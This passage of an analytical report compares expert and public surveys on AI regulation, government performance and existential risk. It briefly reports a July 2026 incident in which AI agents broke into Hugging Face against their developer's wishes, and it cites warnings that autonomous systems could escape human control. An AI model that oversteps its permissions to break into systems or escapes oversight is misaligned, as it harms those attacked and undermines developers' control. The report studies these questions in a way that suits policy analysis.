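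AI researchers may have become more supportive of restraint. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. That majority groups researchers who would like a few extra months of testing between models with those who want development to end. Favouring a slower pace also doesn't imply favouring regulation, since companies could slow down by agreement.

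If the new survey is comparable with earlier ones, opinion has changed a lot. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that in 2023 about 35% of AI researchers wanted slower development, about 35% wanted it faster, and 27% were content with the current pace. Three times as many wanted it "much faster" as "much slower". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey as possibly biased towards alarm, but even so the survey found no majority for slowing down. A rise from 35% to more than 50% could reflect a real change, or it could come from surveying different researchers or offering them different options.

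Some employees of AI companies also want governments involved. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. The petition counts only people who agree with it, so it can't show what share of employees hold this view.

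### Are governments coping?

CFR's respondents were at least as gloomy about government performance as Povaddo's. Only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep pace with AI. However, CFR asked about the situation in 2035, and about "different countries" in general. Brandt and Segal write in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that almost all respondents agreed governments are failing to keep pace. This presents a forecast as a view of the present, and it overlooks the middle answer, "neither lagging nor keeping pace", which some of the other 95% may have chosen.

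A third of CFR's respondents stopped before reaching this question, but their absence can't have reversed the result. About 12 of the 237 people who completed every section (5%) thought that institutions would keep pace. If all 119 who answered only the first two sections had agreed with them, the share would have been 37%, still well under half.

More than 80% of CFR's respondents expected low coherence in international AI governance by 2035, and the median coherence score was 29 on a scale from 0 to 100. This is weaker evidence than it seems that respondents expected governments to fail to cope with AI, because the questionnaire defined full fragmentation as each major country running its own competing framework. Governance would count as fragmented if the United States, China and the EU each enforced strict but different laws, even though all three might be coping.

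CFR also asked where a gap between institutions and AI was most likely to cause instability. Respondents' top concerns included job losses, democratic backsliding, and regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. The questionnaire offered only four named answers: these three and courts being unable to deal with harm caused by AI. Many respondents did worry about capture, but they might not have raised it if CFR hadn't listed it.

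More than 70% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, but this doesn't by itself show that an accident is the most likely trigger for change. Respondents were rating the effect of an accident if one happened, not choosing the most likely cause of reform. More than 70% also thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent.

In written comments, some of IST's respondents criticised their own side of government, complaining that senior officials lacked technical expertise and that government depended on AI companies for information. One predicted that safety would "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development. IST does not say how many respondents made such comments, so it is unclear how common these views were. A firmer result is that 61% put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to keep pursuing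 US leadership in AI.

The two Delphi panels offer only indirect evidence. The average expert on Saeri and colleagues' panel gave governance failure, one of 24 risks in the study, about a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. Ojanen and colleagues' panel considered the most desirable policies, such as giving citizens more say, less likely to happen.

| Study | Respondents | Is more regulation needed? | Are governments coping? |
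|---|---|---|---|
| Povaddo | 301 policy professionals, before 3 May 2026 | Nine in ten called regulation necessary | Most said governments were falling short |
| Brandt and Segal | 362 foreign policy experts, April–June 2026 | Not asked | 5% expected domestic institutions to keep pace by 2035 |
| IST | 111 US national security practitioners, April–July 2026 | 93% of 42 cybersecurity experts wanted mandatory rules on AI cyber risks | Some criticised officials' lack of expertise |
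| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI risk experts, September–November 2025 | Not asked; governments and developers rated most responsible for acting | Not asked; governance failure given about a 14% chance of causing catastrophe |
| Ojanen and colleagues | 29 European AI policy experts, mid-2024 | Enforcement mattered more than the scope of the law | The most desirable policies seemed less likely to happen |

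### Which dangers come first?

The groups differ more over which risks governments should address. In IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), respondents put deliberate misuse by adversaries first, for instance to build biological or cyber weapons, and 72% ranked it among their top three threats to US national security. Automated disinformation came second. The European panel's top concern was the concentration of power (55%, or 12 of the 22 people who answered), followed by disinformation (46%) and discrimination by algorithms (41%).

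The panel assembled by Saeri and colleagues fell between these two groups. Asked to name their top three concerns, 27% of the experts chose weapons and cyberattacks and 24% chose the concentration of power. If they had picked at random from the 24 risks, each risk would have received 12.5%, so experts chose the leading concern only about twice as often as they would have by chance. They agreed that there was a lot to worry about, but no single risk was in the top three for most of them.

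Some of these differences come from the questions. IST asked about threats to national security, which brings foreign enemies to mind, while Ojanen and colleagues asked about risks to democratic societies. A general asked about risks to democratic societies might answer as the Europeans did. But the respondents' jobs probably matter too, since people tend to notice the dangers they deal with at work.

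The respondent who made the "back seat" remark was predicting what would happen under pressure to deregulate, not stating a preference, so the remark doesn't show that security professionals rank safety low. IST's respondents also wanted firm limits in their own field. 96% agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% agreed that AI should not autonomously control the systems for commanding them. The main difference from the European panel is that IST's respondents see danger from hostile states and criminals, while the Europeans see it from powerful companies.

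This matters for the finding that governments are falling short, because people can make that complaint for opposite reasons. TechTarget argues that policymakers respond quickly to cybersecurity and misuse but give much less attention to jobs, fairness and the concentration of power. If so, a government could satisfy many of IST's respondents and still disappoint most of the European panel. Restricting powerful models to a few vetted companies might even please IST's respondents while making the European panel's main worry worse.

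### What the catastrophe figures mean

Saeri and colleagues found that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, but they warn against reading this as a prediction that a catastrophe is very likely. They did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur, and the risks overlap, so readers can't add the percentages together. The figures also assume that nobody takes further precautions.

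The researchers defined a catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like privacy or democracy. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks were already causing more damage than that each year. They acknowledge that the different kinds of harm may not be equally severe. An expert could therefore give a high probability while thinking mainly of large financial losses from fraud.

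The percentages are also averages, which a minority of high estimates can raise. If four in five experts gave a risk a 2% chance and the fifth gave it 50%, the average would be 11.6%, even though most considered a catastrophe very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues found sharp disagreement over how likely the worst outcomes were. The count of 18 is also uncertain. False information, one of the five risks rated most severe, averaged 12.8%, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 8.9% to 18.1%, so the true average could be below the 10% threshold.

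Other experts have given much lower probabilities for deadlier events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a deadly global catastrophe involving AI a 0.08% chance by 2030 if progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. A handful of extreme answers has little effect on a median, unlike an average. The definition of a catastrophe matters at least as much as the choice between the two. Saeri and colleagues point out that one earlier forecasting tournament counted only events with at least 800 million deaths, while their own threshold was 1 million.

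IST's survey, which the same institute helped to run, set the threshold at 10 million deaths by 2050. In that survey, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of this happening, and 61% found the danger at or above what they would accept. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample must have put the chance below 5% and still considered it at or past their limit.

Survey organisers can make respondents sound more alarmed than they were. Mauro reports that at the launch of the IST report, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But according to IST, 33% expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way for humans to regain it.

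### Did the same kind of worried people answer every survey?

The four groups were recruited in different ways but could still be wrong in the same direction, because people who find AI alarming had an extra reason to answer, as they did in Povaddo's survey. Saeri and colleagues say that experts who volunteer may be more concerned than experts in general. Their participants also rated only the risks they specialised in, and people may choose a speciality because it worries them.

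The groups also overlap. The MIT-led study lists Tkeshelashvili among its many co-authors, a large number of whom served on its panel. One person can't shift either result, but the overlap shows that the two teams drew on the same professional circles. People in those circles read the same reports and go to the same meetings, so they partly share opinions before any survey starts.

The respondents had also seen the same news. CFR and IST began collecting answers on 30 April 2026, shortly after the AI company Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws at unusual speed, and Povaddo finished by 3 May. But recent events can't be the whole explanation, because the MIT-led panel was already worried in autumn 2025. None of these surveys reflects the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Tkeshelashvili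 said she was sure it would have influenced IST's results.

General pessimism may also play a part. In late 2025, the Atlantic Council, another US think tank, surveyed 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners for its *Global Foresight 2036*, and 63% expected the world to be worse off in 2036. People that pessimistic would probably predict that institutions will fall behind on most things, and CFR's respondents have similar backgrounds and were forecasting almost the same period.

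A shared bias limits how much extra surveys can help. Suppose that several surveys ask an identical question, that each has an error of its own of about 10 percentage points, and that all of them also share an error of 10 points. If the errors are unrelated to each other, the typical error in the average of k surveys is:

√(shared error² + own error²/k)

This is 14.1 points for one survey and 11.2 for four, and it never drops below 10 no matter how many more are added. The real surveys asked different questions, which makes their agreement even harder to measure.

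Worried respondents probably don't explain all of these results. CFR recruited people because they belonged to foreign policy organisations, not because they had shown concern about AI, yet its result on institutions was the most lopsided of all. CFR's respondents were also fairly optimistic about AI's effects on science and health care, and 88% of IST's cybersecurity experts expected it to bring significant or transformational gains for defence. People answering out of simple alarm would be less likely to distinguish AI's benefits from its risks in this way.

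The best check on the regulation findings is still the 2023 survey of randomly selected US local officials, 74% of whom supported government regulation of AI. That is a large majority, though smaller than the one among Povaddo's respondents, as one would expect if specialist panels lean somewhat towards regulation.

The newer surveys therefore strengthen Povaddo's finding on governments more than its finding on regulation. CFR's survey of its members, who are mostly American, supports the view that public institutions are not keeping up. The only directly comparable new figure on whether regulation is necessary comes from 42 cybersecurity experts. The other surveys add little to Povaddo's European results on either question, because CFR had few European respondents, IST surveyed the US national security community, and the European panel of 29 people answered two years earlier.

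## What does it mean when four in ten call AI an existential threat?

A respondent who calls AI an existential threat could mean that it may kill everyone, or that it may leave people alive but permanently unable to control their own future. Others use the phrase for the collapse of jobs, courts or elections, or for any very serious danger. The strict definition includes extinction and permanent loss of control, but it includes a collapse of institutions only if people could never rebuild them.

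Without Povaddo's question wording, readers can't rule out any of these meanings. Povaddo lists the labour market and "existential concerns" as separate subjects of the survey, but respondents could still have been thinking of job losses when they answered about existential threats. The headline also omits what AI threatens. Someone who lobbies for newspapers might call AI an existential threat to journalism without fearing for humanity's survival.

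Pollsters get different figures when they ask about each meaning separately. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. So at least 10% thought loss of control was likely but did not say the same of destruction.

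Offering job losses as a separate answer can draw even more respondents away from the "threat to humanity" option. The Center Square's *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* reports a poll in which 33% of registered voters said AI was a threat to humanity and needed federal regulation. Another 31% chose an answer that also called for regulation but said AI would eliminate many jobs and was not a threat to humanity. Without that option, some of these voters might have chosen "threat to humanity" as the closest way to express alarm. The 33% could also understate how many voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, because the answer didn't suit those who opposed federal regulation.

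### How the question changes the answer

Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction this century. They should say yes if asked whether AI *could* threaten humanity, since the danger only has to be possible. They would probably also agree that AI *is* a threat, because people use that word for unlikely dangers such as earthquakes. But they should say no if asked whether AI is *likely* to cause extinction.

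A question about worry is harder to interpret. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, pointed out in 2023 that people who say they are "concerned" about extinction may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that it makes them anxious. The person in the example might be very concerned in the second sense but rarely think about AI.

Asking people for a probability avoids much of this ambiguity if the pollster defines the event and gives a date. IST's question about 10 million deaths by 2050 did both. But many people have never put a number on such a risk and may invent one on the spot.

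Because of these differences, the share of Americans who seemed to fear AI ranged from 4% to 61% across polls taken within a few weeks of each other in the spring of 2023.

| What pollsters asked in spring 2023 | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could threaten humanity | Reuters/Ipsos | 61% said yes |
| How concerned people were that AI might end the human race | YouGov | 46% somewhat or very concerned |
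| How likely AI was to cause extinction, with no date | YouGov | 44% somewhat or very likely |
| How likely AI was to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% moderately likely or more |
| How likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% moderately likely or more |
| Which cause of extinction was most likely | Rethink Priorities | 4% chose AI |

The Reuters/Ipsos figure comes from *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023), which paraphrases the survey question. Some respondents "strongly" agreed, so the question was probably an agree/disagree item, a format that tends to inflate agreement. Only 22% disagreed. Meyer's headline changed "could threaten humanity" to "existential threat", and Povaddo's result could have been reworded in the same way between questionnaire and headline.

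Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults in April 2023. It recruited them from an opt-in website and adjusted the results to match the population. It published its findings on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a danger to humanity. The survey's low figures are more convincing because an organisation in that movement had no obvious reason to want them.

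The date in the question explains only part of the drop from 44% to 22%. YouGov counted people who answered "somewhat likely", while Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" as an answer and left the people who chose it out of the 22%. Some people who chose "somewhat" in YouGov's poll would probably have chosen "slightly" in Rethink Priorities' poll.

Answers also depend on how a pollster describes AI. In January 2023, Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities didn't use that phrase, and 48% of its respondents expected more good than harm. It also gave respondents more levels of good and harm to choose from, so the description may not explain the whole gap.

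Embarrassment could also affect answers, because some respondents may fear looking unhinged if they predict extinction, or naive if they don't. To test this, Rethink Priorities asked people what percentage of their fellow Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said so themselves. Some people might have hidden their fear, or they might just have overestimated everyone else's. Policy professionals have a reputation for good judgement to protect, so either kind of embarrassment could have affected Povaddo's figure.

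### Before and after September 2026

Povaddo finished its interviews by early May 2026, about four months before fear of AI became front-page news in the United States. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and publicly warned that neither company was acting responsibly. A week later, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging. Povaddo's four in ten reflects what US policy professionals thought before both this alarm and the July break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't be read as current opinion.

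Public First, a London polling company, questioned 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, at the height of the alarm. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

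The share of respondents who feared the destruction of humanity depends on which answers are counted. It was 17% for near-certainty alone, 37% with "significant" risk included, and 63% with "moderate" risk included as well. News reports used the largest figure and rounded it up to "about two-thirds". If Povaddo offered a similar scale, four in ten choosing the top answer would show much more concern than four in ten choosing any of the top three.

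Quinnipiac University's September poll found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). This is the highest of the figures, and the question was also the easiest to agree with, because respondents needed only to be somewhat concerned about something that could happen. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) calls a similar finding "fear" in its headline, which sounds stronger than "somewhat concerned".

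In 2023, 61% already agreed that AI could threaten humanity, so the 73% figure does not prove that September's events frightened the country. The closest thing to a trend comes from YouGov, which found that the share of people who thought AI was likely to end humanity went from 44% in spring 2023 to 53% in October 2025. If the two questions were similar enough to compare, part of the increase came well before Coxon resigned. Policy professionals have probably become more worried too, since they follow the news closely, but no survey has yet measured by how much.

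Trump voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters in 2023, but the order has since reversed. In 2023, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters saw a possible threat to humanity. In September 2026, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The polls asked different questions, which could explain a change in overall concern but less easily explains the reversal. President Trump's dismissal of such fears may have persuaded some supporters. Povaddo's US figure could therefore depend on how many Republicans and Democrats answered, and having too many of either might skew it in the opposite direction than it would have in 2023.

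### Believing in a threat without ranking it first

People can sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity and still care more about something else. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 22% thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely, but only 4% named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and climate change, asteroids and pandemics also ranked above AI. Day to day, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot.

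The same confusion can make people look less concerned than they are. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* reports that only 3% of AI researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, and presents this as correcting media hype. The figure does show that extinction wasn't most researchers' main concern. But a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance could still name misinformation first because it is already happening, and would then not be counted in the 3%.

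In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find which messages about AI were most likely to make someone sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

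Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents saw each message about three times on average, in different combinations, and the researchers used about 16,000 of these comparisons to score all 18 messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as very important.

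Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, they ranked fourth of six.

The scores are relative, though, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't check whether anyone signed a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could drag down the average. This happened to mental health. Without a line about an AI therapist making someone doubt reality, the theme's average rose to about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

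Trippenbach and colleagues consider the risk of extinction real and want the public to press for action on it, but argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond poorly to dangers outside their own experience. The message test didn't examine these explanations, but its results fit the idea that messages about vivid dangers work better, because those about weapons of mass destruction, which are also a catastrophic risk, did moderately well.

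Their review of earlier polls makes the gap between concern and priority clearer. About 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and 57% were concerned about jobs in a June 2025 survey of five countries, yet messages about jobs did far better than messages about losing control. But while people in the focus groups cared a lot about jobs, they often thought it was up to them to retrain rather than up to politicians to help.

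Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test on the general public almost a year before the September alarm, so extinction messages might do better now. Policy professionals may also react differently from the public, since their work requires them to think about remote risks. But officials answer to voters, so a legislator who privately calls AI an existential threat might still campaign on jobs and child safety.

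### A priority or a distraction?

People who want governments to make existential risk a high priority argue that AI companies are building systems they may be unable to control, and that competition keeps them from stopping. According to *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026), Coxon warned that increasingly autonomous AI systems, and later self-improving ones, could escape meaningful human control. In the resignation post, quoted in TheWrap, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected everyone else to be less responsible.

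Some AI safety researchers put the danger very high. David Krueger, who helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that extinction was "more likely than not" unless governments changed course. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% within a decade but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

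The case for action would hold even if these numbers were lower. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, and after an extinction nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Waiting for proof is therefore riskier than it would be with an ordinary product. A group of AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government wrote in The Elders' declaration *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (27 March 2026) that AI was advancing so quickly that "the current gap in governance is becoming a crisis".

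Critics reply that multiplying a made-up probability by an enormous harm can justify almost anything. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) notes that nuclear weapons destroy cities and pandemics spread through populations, and asks, "What does the AI apocalypse look like in concrete terms?" It argues that warnings of doom flatter AI developers by presenting them as the only people who understand the danger and can contain it.

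Others see a commercial motive, because a product powerful enough to end the world would attract investors. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the possibility that AI could destroy humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, argue that if companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public that funds it should demand more than promises of economic growth. Meyer made a similar complaint in 2023, adding that attention to theoretical threats came at the expense of existing ones such as disinformation and bias.

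Coxon's resignation is hard to explain as marketing, because Coxon quit and accused the company of recklessness. Coxon also pointed to the race to explain why people who believed in the danger would still build the technology. In Politico's poll of the public, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful. This suggests that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't show that the risk is high, because sincere people can be wrong.

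The concerned side can better answer the charge of distraction by arguing that governments have largely ignored existential risk. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) argues that governments then disregarded this warning, and cites the Trump administration's request that Congress override state AI safety laws. If that is right, existential risk can't have taken much of officials' time away from bias or jobs. But it could still crowd out those subjects in the news, where it has received far more coverage since September.

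People who worry about AI can cite the July break-in as a real case of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes, and so as evidence that the threat is concrete. Critics can answer that breaking into a company's computers is a long way from killing everyone, and that security rules and courts already deal with break-ins. The two sides would still disagree about whether later, far more powerful systems would fail in the same way, and one incident isn't enough evidence to settle that.

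Officials can work on both existential and more immediate AI risks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks but learn enough about the existential one to recognise it as systems become more capable. Some measures help with both, such as outside testing before a release, which could reveal that a model helps fraudsters and that it evades its developer's controls. But an agency that assigns its few engineers to loss of control has fewer people to check hiring software for bias.

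The demand for regulation in Povaddo's survey also doesn't depend on who is right about extinction. About nine in ten respondents in the whole sample called regulation necessary. If the share was similar among US respondents, at least half of them called regulation necessary without calling AI an existential threat.

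## Does the public want the same thing?

Most of the public in the United States and Europe wants AI regulation too. About two-thirds of Americans say their government has done too little to regulate AI, and four in five people in the EU want careful regulation even if it constrains developers. Both majorities are smaller than the nine in ten among Povaddo's respondents, but much of the difference could come from the questions, since none of these pollsters asked policy professionals and the public the same one.

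### Has the US government done too little?

The most reliable US figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which twice asked members of a probability-based panel whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March, 65% said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. In June and July, 68% said too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much.

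Chance could explain the rise. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. Comparing the two answers from each of the 1,241 people who took part both times is a more sensitive test, because it removes differences between the samples. On that measure the average rise was 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 7.1, which only just includes zero. Demand for regulation may have grown a little that spring, but the evidence is too weak to be confident. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area, by contrast, clearly grew, from 49% to 61%.

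Annenberg's question is close to Povaddo's question on government performance, and the results are compatible, since "most" of Povaddo's respondents could easily mean two-thirds. Annenberg's result is harder to compare with Povaddo's finding that nine in ten consider regulation necessary. People who told Annenberg that the government had done about the right amount may have approved of the existing rules, or they may have been glad that there were so few. The share of the public that considered regulation necessary in February and March would have been about 65% if none of these people did, and 91%, the same as among policy professionals, if all of them did.

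Fear of AI increases the demand for regulation but doesn't fully explain it. Among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little. So did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive, though that group had only 84 people.

### Which measures win support?

Large majorities of Americans also support specific rules. Verasight polled 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June for its July report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Of those polled, 89% wanted to make AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent experts to review those systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

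These figures are high partly because almost everyone picked a side. The four answers on publishing test results, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", add up to 100%, so Verasight apparently didn't count anyone as unsure. When it asked who should have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. Without the unsure group, the government's share was 75%. Support seems to weaken somewhat as the government's power grows, from 89% for publishing test results to 80% for blocking a system and about 75% for overruling a company.

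In Verasight's poll, 43% of respondents thought that AI companies designed the rules they proposed mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought that the main aim was to protect the public.

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and made them choose between policies. The institute advocates government oversight of advanced AI, so it had an interest in finding support for such oversight. It recruited respondents from opt-in panels but published the full wording of its questions.

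Three of the questions compared the same three policies in different pairs. The first was mandatory safety and security standards, including safeguards against AI that helps make biological weapons or escapes human control. The second was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. The third was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

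| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 20% |

The 63% is misleading as a measure of support for a ban, because only 21% chose a ban when they could have standards instead. A ban on local data centres likewise won 57% against data centres with no AI rules, but 38% against data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety standards. Many voters apparently choose a ban only because the other option is to do nothing.

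Regulation was always likely to poll well against no regulation, particularly after a mention of biological weapons. Milder alternatives did better but still lost. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. These results are a better guide to the debate in Washington, where few people propose having no rules at all.

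The institute's highest level of support, 86%, was for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems. Respondents only had to agree or disagree, without a description of how the switch would work. It could mean cutting the power to a data centre, withdrawing customers' access to a model or controlling the supply of specialised chips, and the costs of these would differ greatly.

Respondents were less united over who should regulate. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 50% would let them regulate until Congress passes a federal law. The institute combines the last two groups to conclude that 70% want states to keep some authority. But one could just as well combine the 50% with the 16% to conclude that 66% would accept federal law replacing state rules at some point. Most voters reject preemption, a federal override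 of state laws, when there are no federal rules to replace them. Annenberg's results from February and March fit this reading, since 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and only 15% wanted the states to.

### What if people hear the case against regulation?

The University of Maryland's 2025 survey addressed an objection that opponents of regulation could raise to these polls, that most respondents had never heard a good argument against it. Respondents read a short briefing on each proposal, judged arguments for and against it, and then said whether they favoured it (Program for Public Consultation, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Experts on both sides of the debate had checked that the briefings were balanced and the arguments were the strongest available. Majorities found arguments on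 both sides convincing.

Large majorities still supported the rules after reading both sides. For example, 79% favoured making AI programs pass a government test before anyone could use them for important decisions in areas such as hiring, health care or banking. At least 59% had accepted each opposing argument, so most people who saw some truth in the warnings about innovation must have decided that other considerations mattered more.

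Other measures had similar support. Government audits of AI programs already in use had 78% support, and 74% of respondents would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained these programs. Bans on deepfakes in political advertisements and compulsory labels on publicly shared deepfakes each had 80% support.

The survey can't show how many people the opposing arguments persuaded, because it had no comparison group that answered without reading them. The closest substitute is the AI Policy Institute's question on mandatory safety testing before release, which 71% supported and 13% opposed without a briefing. That question covered different systems, but it gives no sign that support for testing collapses after a debate. A real campaign against regulation would be a harder test, because it would last for months and companies could warn voters about their own jobs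 or the loss of a product they use.

Americans' support for specific AI rules has been broad and stable. Support for testing AI programs before use was 81% in March 2024 and 79% in 2025, while support for audits went from 77% to 78%. Support fell most for a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control, from 81% to 74%. Americans therefore supported these rules by similar margins well before the warnings and incidents of 2026.

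### How far apart are the parties?

Republicans and Democrats give similar answers about particular rules. In the Maryland survey, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured testing AI programs before use. Overall support was 79%, so people outside the two parties must have been less supportive than either. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans supported mandatory standards. The widest partisan gap it found was on controlling exports of AI technology to adversaries, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported.

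The gap between the parties is much wider when people judge the government's record. In Annenberg's June and July interviews, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Many Republicans who want safety rules may be reluctant to criticise a government led by their own party. If so, the 22-point difference partly reflects attitudes to President Trump. Povaddo's question on government performance could have divided its US respondents in the same way.

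Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, and AI regulation was narrowly the least divisive. The share who said "better" was 65 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, compared with 66 points on prescription drug prices and about 75 on the economy and immigration. In both parties, 22% thought Harris would have done about the same on AI, which is a stronger sign that the parties have not yet taken fixed positions on it.

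Opinion divides less reliably by age. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, concern about AI rose from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those over 64. Annenberg found the opposite pattern, with 47% of adults under 30 and 30% of those over 64 expecting AI's effect on the country to be negative. The questions differed, but the conflict is a reason to be cautious about subgroups in opt-in polls. Annenberg's probability sample is the safer guide, and in it younger and older adults were about equally likely to say that the government had done too little.

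### Do Europeans agree?

The broadest recent evidence from the EU is the Special Eurobarometer on the Digital Decade, the European Commission's annual poll across the member states. Pollsters interviewed people in February and March 2026, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026). The Commission's *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents wanted careful regulation of AI development to ensure safety.

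The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports on a question that gave a drawback for each option. People could favour careful regulation "even if this means that AI developers face some constraints", or as few restrictions as possible "even if this means some safety risks". Fifteen percent chose the second option. This is better evidence of public support for regulation than a simple yes would be, but the drawback given for regulation was mild and fell on developers.

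The same survey found that 51% of Europeans thought the EU protected their digital rights well, up from 44% a year earlier. That question covers far more than AI, but the result illustrates that people can want strict rules and also think the authorities are doing a decent job.

Britons seem less certain. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, draws on interviews conducted from 16 to 22 April, shortly before Povaddo published its survey, with 2,000 people aged 16 and over. Of these, 66% wanted close regulation of AI companies to minimise unintended harm, even if it slowed innovation. Only 13% wanted companies to be free to develop AI as fast as possible, and 21% didn't know.

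The institute put the same choice to 506 senior decision-makers in British businesses. Again, 66% wanted close regulation, but 29% preferred free development and only 5% didn't know. These groups are easier to compare without the undecided respondents.

| Group | For regulation | Against | Undecided | For regulation, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public, February–March 2026 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 84% |
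| UK public, April 2026 | 66% | 13% | 21% | 84% |
| UK employers, April 2026 | 66% | 29% | 5% | 69% |
| US likely voters, June 2026: required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% | 75% |

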